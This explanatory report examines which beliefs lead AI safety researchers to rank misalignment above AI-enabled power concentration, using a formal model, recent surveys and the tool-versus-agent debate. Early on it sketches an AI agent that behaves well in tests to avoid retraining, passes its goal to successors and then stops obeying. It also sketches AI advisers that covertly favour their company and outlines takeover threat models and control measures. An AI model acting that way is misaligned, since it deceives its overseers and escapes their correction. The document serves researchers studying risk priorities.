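# Empirical beliefs that predict whether an AI safety researcher puts misalignment first

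## The two risks and what it takes to rank them

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. Many researchers in the field take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, and think it could end in catastrophe. They disagree about which risk matters most. Some worry most about AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Others worry more about AI that does exactly what its owners ask, because a small group of owners could use it to seize power. Still others care most about a wider set of harms to society.

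The disagreement matters in practice because money and skilled people are scarce, and time spent on one danger is unavailable for another. Part of it seems to come from factual disagreements about whether AI will act as an agent or stay a tool, how hard it is to give it the right goals, how quickly it will improve, and how much trust governments and AI companies deserve. Whether any of these beliefs *should* change a researcher's ranking depends on exactly what the researcher is ranking, and the usual terms are vague enough to obscure this.

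### What the terms cover

*Misalignment* means an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. It can be undramatic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks, gives the example of a system whose confident answers pass human checks even though the system "knows", in the paper's deliberately broad sense of the word, that they are wrong.

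Misalignment could lead to *AI takeover*, in which misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future. The standard argument for expecting this rests on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system has a reason to gather them whatever its goal. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the argument as credible but don't call it established. The argument is strongest for goals without limits in space and time. For example, a goal of maximizing pleasure might give a system a reason to seize power, while an instruction to have fun tonight would not.

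Suppose a company uses thousands of copies of an AI agent to build its next model. Training has left the agent with an open-ended goal that nobody chose, such as maximizing some performance score forever. The agent behaves well in tests because the company would retrain it if it didn't. The agent then builds the same goal into its successors. Once those successors run factories, computer networks and drones, they stop taking instructions.

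*Power concentration* means a person or small group gaining extreme and lasting power by using AI that obeys them, so it requires no such malfunction. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional scenario. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development into one classified project under a nine-seat council, and Apex secures three of the seats. The council's AI advisers all run on Apex's architecture and quietly favour Apex. When the president proposes blocking an Apex merger, the council's economic models forecast collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 Apex's executives could openly take control of the council but don't need to.

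*Human takeover* is the extreme case of power concentration, in which a person or small group takes control of a state or of the world. In AXRP's episode 46, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson discusses a report on AI-enabled coups that he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. He first explains how coups work without AI. In a military coup, senior officers send troops to the important buildings and announce over the radio that they have won, and other soldiers fall in line largely because they expect everyone else to. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check is left, as happened over many years in Venezuela.

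Both kinds of coup depend on human cooperation, which people can withdraw. Davidson recalls a military government in Ghana that faced such wide discontent that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic regime. Sufficiently capable AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation a coup now needs. For example, a president whose army consisted largely of robots built to obey the commander-in-chief could order them to surround the legislature without relying on human officers who might refuse.

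80,000 Hours uses "power concentration" more strictly than this, to mean a world in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. By that definition, the president's coup is only a step towards power concentration, since no single government makes all the important decisions today. Someone can therefore consistently think a coup is fairly likely and full concentration is unlikely, and two researchers who give different probabilities for "power concentration" may be talking about different events.

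The *broader set of risks* covers everything other than misalignment. Shah and colleagues sort harms from AI into four areas: misalignment, misuse, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to cause harm, such as a hacker who gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure. An example of a mistake is an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues warn that the four areas overlap and do not cover every harm.

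Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user causing harm *against the developer's intent*. This definition covers a hacker but not an AI company's chief executive who uses the company's own models to take power, because then the developer is causing the harm. A researcher who says that "misuse" comes first may have terrorists, presidents or chief executives in mind, and these threats call for quite different work.

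### Two arguments with the same first step

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar lay out the two takeover risks as parallel arguments, each with three steps.

| Step | AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

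Anyone who doubts that superhuman AI is coming has the same reason to discount both risks. The third step is also nearly the same for each, since an AI system that can hack an army's drones can do so on anyone's behalf. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about the second step.

The two entries in that row partly conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a would-be dictator needs AI aligned well enough to carry out his plans, and that operators of a badly misaligned AGI could not use it to set up a dictatorship. So for any one system at any one time, the more firmly a researcher believes the left-hand entry, the less likely they should consider the right-hand one. But how much alignment a power grab requires depends on the circumstances, and a world with many AI systems can contain both obedient and disobedient ones. Both entries can also be false, because the AI might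 do as its users intend while control over it stays spread among many people, so finding alignment easy does not show that power concentration is likely.

Two cases are borderline under these definitions. An AI system that faithfully obeys a dictator is a case of power concentration, not misalignment, even if the orders are monstrous, because the system pursues the goals its user intends. When people hand one decision after another to AI systems, with no seizure of power and no single culprit, they face a structural risk from the broader set, often called "gradual disempowerment".

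### Cruxes, and three claims that are easy to run together

A *crux* is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion too. *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2017), a guide to productive disagreement, gives the example of someone who thinks middle-school students should wear uniforms because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor children to judge one another by their clothes. This belief is a crux if learning that it was false would be enough to make the person stop supporting uniforms. If they would still support uniforms for the sake of discipline, the belief was only one of several reasons. A double crux is a crux for both sides. In this example, the opponent of uniforms would also have to change their mind if the claim about clothes turned out to be true.

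Researchers who disagree about AI need not share a crux. One may put misalignment first because she expects AI agents with goals of their own, and would switch to power concentration if she came to expect only tools. Her colleague may put power concentration first because he distrusts governments, and persuading him that agents are coming might not change his ranking. Some people have no single crux. Sabien allows for somebody with eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be sufficient. I expect that to be common on a question this complicated, so a belief can matter a lot to someone's ranking and still fail the test for a crux.

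Sabien also advises asking how to divide the next $10,000 between research and advertising, because that is easier to answer than which of the two is more important. The same advice applies to AI risk, so *priority* here means where a researcher thinks the next unit of money or labour should go, not which risk they think is largest.

Three claims about beliefs and priorities need separate evidence:

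- A belief *goes with* a priority if researchers who hold the belief tend to share the priority. A survey that asks about both can establish this.
- A belief *causes* a priority if changing the belief would change the priority. This is the claim that calling something a crux makes about one person. A survey taken once cannot establish it, because the influence may run the other way (someone who spends five years on alignment may come to see alignment as hard) or both may come from a third source, such as the people a researcher trained with.
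- A belief *justifies* a priority if, supposing the belief were true, it would be a good reason for the priority. No survey bears on this, since it is a matter of argument.

A researcher can hold a belief that would justify a change of priority and never act on it. A belief can also lead people toward a priority that it doesn't support.

### A model of the ranking

The following model is original to this report. It covers only justification, meaning which risk should get the next unit of work given a set of beliefs.

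| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | chance that AI becomes capable enough for either risk |
| g | chance that such AI is agentic, meaning that it plans and acts over long stretches toward a goal |
| m | chance that agentic AI takes over |
| h | chance of a human takeover if AI does not take over |
| L_M, L_H | loss from an AI takeover and from a human takeover, compared with a future that has neither |
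| t_M, t_H | share of each risk that one more unit of work removes |

An AI takeover requires capable AI, which must be agentic, and which must then take over. The chance of all this is c·g·m. Multiplying by the loss L_M gives the expected loss, and one more unit of work removes the share t_M of it:

Priority of misalignment = c·g·m·L_M·t_M

A human takeover also requires capable AI. It further requires that AI has not taken over, which has the chance 1 − g·m and includes the futures in which AI never becomes agentic at all. Then a person or group must succeed, with chance h:

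Priority of power concentration = c·(1 − g·m)·h·L_H·t_H

Dividing the first expression by the second gives

Ratio = [g·m / ((1 − g·m)·h)] × (L_M / L_H) × (t_M / t_H)

Misalignment comes first when the ratio is above one, and power concentration when it is below.

Because c, the probability of powerful AI, cancels out of the comparison, someone who thinks powerful AI is nearly certain and someone who thinks it is unlikely should rank the two risks the same way if they agree on everything else. Their disagreement still matters for whether to work on AI risk or on another problem, such as pandemics. A belief about *when* AGI will arrive can change the ranking only through the other terms, for instance if an early arrival leaves one kind of work less time to produce results.

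The expression g·m/(1 − g·m) is the odds of an AI takeover, given capable AI. Odds rise steeply as the probability approaches 1. Raising it from 50% to 90%, for example, multiplies the odds by nine. Two researchers who both call AI takeover "likely" can therefore differ greatly in how strongly they favour misalignment work.

Of the terms left in the ratio, g, m, h and both t's are empirical, though nobody can yet measure them well. The losses depend partly on facts, such as what a dictator with an obedient AI workforce would do with the rest of humanity and whether people would survive an AI takeover. They also depend on a value judgment about how bad it is for nearly everyone to lose their political voice while living in material comfort.

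Discussions of risk most often leave out the t's. 80,000 Hours rates power-seeking AI takeover as its top problem and still places power concentration among the most pressing problems, partly because, by its count, only a few dozen people work on it, and fewer full-time. *Neglectedness*, how little work a problem gets relative to its size, tends to raise t because the first people to arrive can pick the most useful tasks. But t can be low even for a neglected problem. 80,000 Hours also warns that publicising the danger could give power-seekers ideas or set off a scramble for power, and it advises most people for now to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. t_H could be negative for badly chosen work.

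A researcher's probability of catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of which risk they put first. A survey that asks for the chance of an AI takeover collects an estimate of c·g·m. That estimate leaves out h, the losses and the t's, and it includes c, which doesn't affect the ranking.

### What the model leaves out

The formula treats the two kinds of work as separate, and they are not. Preventing an AI takeover does not deliver a safe future; it delivers a future in which a human takeover can still happen, with chance h. Counting this, one more unit of alignment work saves

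c·g·m·t_M·(L_M − h·L_H)

instead of c·g·m·t_M·L_M. The correction is small if human takeover is unlikely or much the milder outcome. For someone who thinks human takeover both likely and about as bad as AI takeover, it removes most of the value of alignment work. And if h·L_H exceeds L_M, which requires a human takeover to be the worse of the two, the value turns negative.

Alignment work may also raise h. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they make AI systems more useful to whoever controls them. They think this tradeoff varies with the technique and the setting, and that alignment methods could in principle avoid it. But a widespread belief in a high m could keep h low, because, as 80,000 Hours notes, someone planning a power grab might hold back for fear that the AI would turn on them.

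Power concentration also affects the risk of AI takeover, though even the direction of the effect is unclear. A developer with no rivals would have less reason to skimp on safety, which should lower m, but the struggle to become that developer could make everyone involved more reckless, which should raise it. 80,000 Hours considers both effects and does not claim to know which is larger.

Some work helps with both risks. An alignment audit, which searches an AI system for hidden objectives, can find a goal that emerged by accident in training or a secret loyalty that an executive put there. The model doesn't account for work that helps with both, and a researcher who can do such work may not need to rank the risks before starting.

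The single h also hides a dependence on g. Davidson's worry is about AI that replaces soldiers and officials, and it is hard to see how AI that only answers questions could do that. Write h_tool for the chance of a human takeover if AI stays a tool, and h_agent for the chance if AI is agentic but does not take over. Then

h = [(1 − g)·h_tool + g·(1 − m)·h_agent] / (1 − g·m)

If h_tool is well below h_agent, a researcher who stops believing in AI agents should lower the priority of both risks, and their ranking may change much less than it would under the simple ratio.

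Cancelling c assumes that both risks become possible at the same level of capability. If a general with loyal drones could take over a country using AI too weak to take over on its own, power concentration has its own, larger c, and the two no longer cancel. Finally, h counts only outright human takeovers. It excludes the structural risks and the Apex scenario, in which executives steer everything without seizing anything, so the ratio cannot represent the view of a researcher who puts this broader set of risks first.

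## What surveys show about how researchers rank the risks

Most surveys of AI safety researchers cover how likely they think a catastrophe is, not where they think additional work should go. The best evidence on priorities is a February 2026 survey with 59 respondents, which has some serious problems. A 2020 survey covers only likelihood, but it shows how little the field agreed even about that.

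### The 2020 survey of catastrophe scenarios

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to fill in an online questionnaire, and 75 did. They published the results as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios, or something else, was the cause. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction, or a future that falls permanently and drastically short of what humanity could have achieved.

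| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and humanity loses everything to them |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence |
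| War | People fight a war that becomes an existential catastrophe only because of developments in AI |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI in a way that causes a catastrophe, outside such a war |

The name "Superintelligence" comes from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and "What failure looks like" is a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. All three scenarios involve misaligned AI.

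The median probability for each of the five scenarios lay between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Hardly any respondents considered all the scenarios about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and almost two thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (as sure as one is about fair dice).

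The median respondent gave the three misaligned-AI scenarios a combined probability of 50%, well above the sum of the three separate medians, which was less than 38%. Medians don't add up when people concentrate on different scenarios. If three researchers each put 50% on a different scenario and zero on the other two, the median for each scenario is zero, while the median total is 50%. Researchers in 2020 who agreed that misaligned AI was a leading danger probably also pictured it quite differently, though less starkly than in this example.

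A figure of 50% makes misaligned AI equal to all other causes combined. This doesn't mean it is equal to human takeover, because no scenario was specifically about human takeover. Misuse presumably covered both would-be dictators and terrorists, and some respondents may have counted permanent dictatorship under "other scenarios".

The survey also provides little evidence about priorities. One reader used it to calculate that work on cooperation would be about half as valuable as work on hard alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the results could support this estimate, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and a field of research does not correspond to a single scenario. For example, better cooperation of the right kind could make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

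Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily mean respondents found the scenario less plausible in itself, since they may only have come to expect something else to happen first.

### The 2026 survey of Summit attendees

The Summit on Existential Security is a small event for people who lead work on existential risks. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees whether, "on the current margin", the community working on these risks should direct more or fewer resources to each of several problems. Answers ran from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Fifty-nine attendees agreed to make their answers public.

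Human takeover by means of AI got the highest average score, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the future as good as possible rather than just avoid catastrophe, got +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover got −0.14.

The negative score for misalignment is surprising in a group like this, but it is small. If all 59 people answered, their scores add up to about −8, so the average would have been zero if eight of them had each answered one step higher. The same calculation for human takeover gives +46. These 59 people clearly wanted more work on human takeover, but their average preference for less work on misalignment was close to zero.

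Respondents' views on misaligned AI also varied with when they expected AGI. The organisers asked each person for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone had adopted it. The median answer was 2033. Respondents who gave 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for addressing misaligned AI, and those who gave a later year leaned substantially towards fewer. Nearly all of the negative average score came from the people with later dates.

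This is direct evidence that a factual belief is associated with a priority, and there is not much evidence of that kind. It is thin, though, because a median of 2033 means that at most 29 people can have been in the early group, so a handful of unusual answers could affect the result. It also does not show that expecting AGI sooner caused the difference in priorities, since people who expect AGI soon may also expect it to improve faster once it arrives, or to be harder to align.

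The organisers also asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. People with earlier AGI dates tended to give higher probabilities, but the correlation was only −0.25. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1. This one is negative because *later* years go with *lower* risk.)

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance that a straight-line relationship accounts for. Since 0.25 squared is about 0.06, differences in AGI dates account for about 6% of the variance in risk estimates. The standard deviation of the risk estimates was about 24 percentage points, and predicting them from AGI dates with the best-fitting straight line would still leave errors with a standard deviation of more than 23 points. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just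 above zero, so with only 59 answers, even this weak relationship could be due to chance.

Timelines may still matter for priorities, because the 6% concerns how likely people think a catastrophe is, and the question didn't name a cause. A respondent could reach 25% by considering misaligned AI, an AI-enabled dictatorship, an engineered pandemic or some mixture. The word "disempowerment" was also ambiguous, because some respondents did not apply it to a future in which AI systems are in charge but human values survive. The split over resources was more pronounced than the correlation with risk. People with short timelines may therefore favour alignment work for some reason other than a higher overall probability of catastrophe, such as a lack of time for slower kinds of work.

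### Objections to the Summit survey

Most criticism of the published results was about who had answered and what they had read beforehand. One critic described an echo chamber in which the organisers invite people partly because they share a set of views, recommend memos by some of the most prominent people who hold those views, poll the guests, and then announce that leaders in the field agree. He guessed that the invited circle represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also said the organisers' reading list included several widely read memos that promoted the risk of human takeover as a priority.

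Another commenter named five groups that a representative sample would have to include: people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and people around the AI company Anthropic. An attendee thought that about half of these groups were decently represented.

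One of the organisers accepted that the guest list was selective, which he thought fair for an event about existential risk. He also conceded that some talks and some of the most popular memos stressed human takeover, and that some people had read those memos before answering the survey. But he thought the effect was smaller than the critic implied. Many people had probably answered before they saw the memos or the full agenda, though he did not have complete data on this. Soon after launching the memo platform, the organisers began ordering the memos by attendees' votes, and attendees voted heavily for those on the risks of aligned AI. The survey had been run partly because of disagreements about how to allocate resources.

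The votes are weak evidence because people vote on a memo after reading it. Readers may have favored a memo because they already agreed with it or because it convinced them. Comparing people who answered early with those who answered late would be a better test. The critics are clearly right about selection, which limits the survey to one influential part of the field.

Another survey from 2026 gives some idea of how much the choice of respondents can matter. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, put a set of controversial statements to a panel of 14 researchers and to members of the public in an open online poll. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) covers the public version. None of CaML's reported findings compares misalignment with power concentration. The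 closest is a statement that, at the margin, work on risks of astronomical suffering is more important than work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the public −1.2.

So the two groups gave opposing answers to the same question about priorities. The makeup of the panel probably explains much of the difference. One commenter counted about five of the 14 panelists as mainly animal welfare or digital sentience researchers, and at least two more as focused on suffering or on AI's effect on nonhumans. CaML agreed that the panel leaned that way. The choice of participants could also skew answers to a question about human takeover.

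The wording of the Summit question is also a problem, because it doesn't make clear whether respondents should imagine new money or divide up existing money. With new money, someone can want more for every risk, and a negative score for misalignment means that work on it should shrink even as total funding grows. If the total is fixed, anyone who wants more for human takeover has to take it from another risk, most obviously the one that already receives the most. The critic suspected that respondents had split between these readings, which would make the average hard to interpret.

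Respondents' comments show other ways a score can mislead. One person thought all the listed problems deserved far more support and scored them mainly by how neglected they were. Another wanted to add a pause in AI development as a separate category and rate it "much more". Someone like that might be extremely worried about misalignment without their misalignment score reflecting it much.

The organisers also asked respondents to pick up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the US ranked highest. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which put it tenth of 14. Some of the low enthusiasm for "misaligned AI" may therefore be low enthusiasm for more laboratory research. A treaty that slowed AI development would also reduce the risk of AI takeover, but it would count as policy.

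A few comments gave reasons for prioritising the risk of human takeover other than its being the larger risk. One respondent thought it might be easier to explain to politicians and the public. Another expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, but thought those agencies were a more likely source of authoritarian rule, so outsiders should worry about that instead. In the model, the first comment is a reason to think that t_H is high. The second is partly a belief about how far governments can be trusted.

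### Why the smaller risk may deserve the next dollar

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, ran a separate poll at the same Summit. He asked people to imagine allocating one highly capable person who could work productively on anything, and to rank nine areas for that person. His question comes closer to *priority* as defined here than the organisers' question does, because respondents allocate exactly one additional person and don't have to guess where that person comes from.

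MacAskill combined the rankings with Borda scores, which give an area more points the higher each person places it. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. AI's impact on knowledge and collective decision-making tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risks came fifth. Only 16 people took part, and he warned of the tiny sample and of probable bias in who chose to answer. The respondents also came from the Summit's guest list, so the poll's agreement with the larger survey about human takeover is not independent evidence.

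MacAskill estimates that the effective altruism and AI safety communities devote perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, to AI safety as to extreme power concentration. He sees the new interest in power concentration partly as a correction of that imbalance.

This is an argument from neglectedness, which can be stated precisely in the model. Suppose that each doubling of the work on a risk removes the same fraction of it. The good done by the next unit of work is then inversely proportional to the amount of work already being done. If both risks respond equally well to effort, t_M/t_H is the amount of work on power concentration divided by the amount on misalignment, which MacAskill estimates is between 1/10 and 1/100. Misalignment should then get the next unit only if its expected loss is more than 10 to 100 times that of power concentration.

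A researcher who thinks the expected loss from AI takeover is five times that from human takeover considers misalignment the larger risk. But if 100 people work on misalignment and 10 on power concentration, her next recruit should go to power concentration, where the recruit would do twice as much good. If she could reassign all 110 people, she would split them five to one, with about 92 on misalignment and 18 on power concentration. On the Summit scale, she would therefore answer "more" for human takeover and, with the total fixed, "less" for misaligned AI, even though she wants five sixths of the field to work on misalignment.

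The Summit scores alone can't show whether the attendees were people like her or people who thought human takeover was the larger risk, because either group would produce these results. The attendees' memos suggest there were some of each: according to the organisers' summary, they broadly agreed that risks from aligned AI deserved much more attention and *could* be as important as alignment.

The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. Effort may do less to reduce the risk of power concentration than the risk of misalignment, especially if clumsy work can backfire, as 80,000 Hours warns. A field with a few dozen people may also be unable to train and manage many newcomers at once, and Summit attendees broadly agreed that AI safety is short of talent, not funding. The result also depends on where the resource ratio falls in MacAskill's range. For someone who thinks misalignment carries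 30 times the expected loss, the next recruit should go to misalignment if the ratio is 10 and to power concentration if it is 100. Nobody seems to have made a careful count of resources that would narrow the range, and one would help that person more than another survey of opinions.

### AI researchers at large

Outside the safety field, the misuse of AI by people in power worries more researchers than badly set goals do. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since 2016 surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues, whatever they happen to work on. It published its fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives the shares of respondents who thought various scenarios for the next thirty years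 deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes false information easier to spread | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Authoritarian regimes control their populations; dangerous groups get powerful tools; inequality grows | 69–72% each |
| Powerful AI with badly set goals | 46% |
| AI that causes a catastrophe | 43% |

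The gap between authoritarian control and badly set goals is more than 20 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be noise. But it does not show that respondents rank human takeover above AI takeover. A regime that uses AI to watch its citizens already has power, and may have no prospect of lasting control over the world. "Concern" also mixes how likely something is with how bad it would be. A researcher may be more concerned about surveillance, which is already happening, than about misaligned goals, which she thinks are improbable but would be far worse. Respondents could also mark every scenario as extremely concerning, so they never had to choose between them.

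Many AI researchers in the same survey took catastrophic risks seriously. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety. The sample has biases. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and about 10% responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

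Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. That is compatible with giving it a 10% chance, since a researcher can think a risk quite possible and still worry more about something else.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study with a narrower panel, shows how likelihood and concern differ within a single group. The panel had 272 experts from research, industry, government and civil society. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they rated the risks in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, revising their ratings after seeing one another's reasoning. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, a far lower threshold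 than extinction.

According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 18% for concentration of power. But when they chose the three risks that concerned them most, more included power centralisation (23.5%) than dangerous capabilities (21.6%), a difference of about five people. The two questions had different respondents, because experts estimated likelihood only for risks within their expertise but could choose their top concerns from all 24. "Dangerous capabilities" is also a poor proxy for misalignment, since a takeover by AI and a takeover by people using AI would both require them.

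## Whether AI stays a tool or becomes an agent

A researcher who calls future AI "just a tool" may mean that AI will have no goals of its own, that it will act only when someone asks, or that people will always be able to switch it off. Any one of these can be true without the others. A drone that patrols a border for a month on a general's orders acts mostly unprompted, but it needn't have any goal except the general's. A system that only answers questions could still have a goal and slant every answer to serve it. And a system with no goals at all might be impossible to switch off in practice if hospitals and the power grid had come to depend on it.

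Each claim makes AI takeover less likely if it is true, but none of them rules out human takeover.

| Claim | Why AI takeover becomes less likely | What a would-be dictator still has |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no goals of its own | It has no reason to seize power for itself | Soldiers and officials who never object |
| AI acts only when asked | It needs people to carry out each step of a plan | Expert advice on strategy, surveillance and weapons |
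| People can always switch AI off | They can stop a takeover once they notice it | The switch, if he controls it |

A researcher who believes AI has no goals of its own, but expects it to work unprompted for weeks, should think AI takeover unlikely and human takeover a serious possibility, since such an AI would be useful to a dictator. Someone who expects AI only to give advice when asked has reason to think both kinds of takeover less likely.

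Advice from an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions, could still be very valuable. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a warning from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that even an oracle that worked exactly as intended could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that the operator might have no legitimate claim to that power.

### The case for tools

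Gwern also quotes an early definition of tool AI by Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who used Google Maps as his example. The software calculates which route scores best on distance and traffic, then displays it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky observed that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, and thought this should be the default picture of AGI too.

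In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued against the objection that an AI system able to do almost anything would have to be an agent. He expected developers to automate AI research piece by piece, until they could produce a new AI service for any task somebody wanted done. The whole development process would then have general intelligence, and no single system would need to have it or to rewrite itself.

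In Drexler's picture, agents are one kind of product. A self-driving car is an agent, but it doesn't learn as an individual. The manufacturer pools the experience of all its cars, so N cars gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and it can test each new version before releasing it. Drexler thought a world with services like these would gain little from building an all-purpose agent.

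Drexler did not think a world of AI services would be safe. Services could empower bad actors, and people could use them to build dangerous agents. Several services working together might also behave like an agent that nobody designed, since there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents". So his argument suggests that AI takeover is less likely but still possible, and gives little reason to think human takeover is less likely.

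In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they think people can limit its *power*. An organisation can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, restrict its access to what the task requires, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong.

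They also expect ordinary business caution to filter out dangerous systems. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show that the true risk is zero. They put it in the same class as the asteroid that astronomers, in early 2025, gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because more observation probably won't push it to zero or one. Calling a risk speculative doesn't imply anything about how large it would be if it turned out to be real, so a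 researcher could accept the label and still put misalignment first.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance, concentration of power and the erosion of democracy matter far more than catastrophes, because people using AI for their own ends cause those harms. They also think such harms are unlikely to be existential. Their view of AI as a tool therefore leads them to focus on this broader set of risks rather than specifically on human takeover.

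Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, favour tools for nearly the opposite reason. They think the leading AI companies are working towards general-purpose agents, which humanity could permanently lose control of. They propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain the world without acting in it. It would combine a world model, which generates theories that could account for the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to calculate how probable an answer is.

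Even a forecast can affect the world. For example, a published election prediction might change how people vote, which would let the system make its own predictions come true. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would have the system answer as if it did not exist or its answers had no effect on anything.

They would also use it to guard agents that other people build. The agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if that probability is too high. The limit gets stricter when the estimate is less certain. With a usual limit of 1%, for example, the guardrail might block an action with an estimated 0.5% chance of harm if the true chance could plausibly be 3%. But somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and if a dictator owned the guardrail, he would decide.

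Expecting AI to stay a tool is a reason to worry less about AI takeover, but wanting it to stay one is not. A survey question about whether researchers favour tool AI could therefore group Bengio with Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about how dangerous misalignment is.

### Why competition may favour agents

Gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents, partly because people want results rather than advice. Drivers, for example, want to reach their destination more than they want good directions. People are also slow. If a human check takes up a share s of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/s times as fast. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed, and a rival who removes the human doesn't have this limit.

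The human may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because a human on the other team had made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find a cut-off point on a line, and can test which side of it a point falls on. Locating the cut-off to within a thousandth of the line's length takes on the order of 1,000 tests if the points are random, but only 10 if the program always tests the middle of the remaining stretch, which halves the uncertainty each time. The Go program AlphaGo also benefited from choosing its own moves. It first learned to predict the moves in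 human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

This argument relies on a very broad sense of "agent". A program that picks its next question is choosing an action, but that doesn't give it any reason to want power. Grace of AI Impacts makes a similar point about the economic argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace points out that "goal-directed" is vague, and that the kind of goal-directedness markets reward may not be the kind that leads a system to take over the world.

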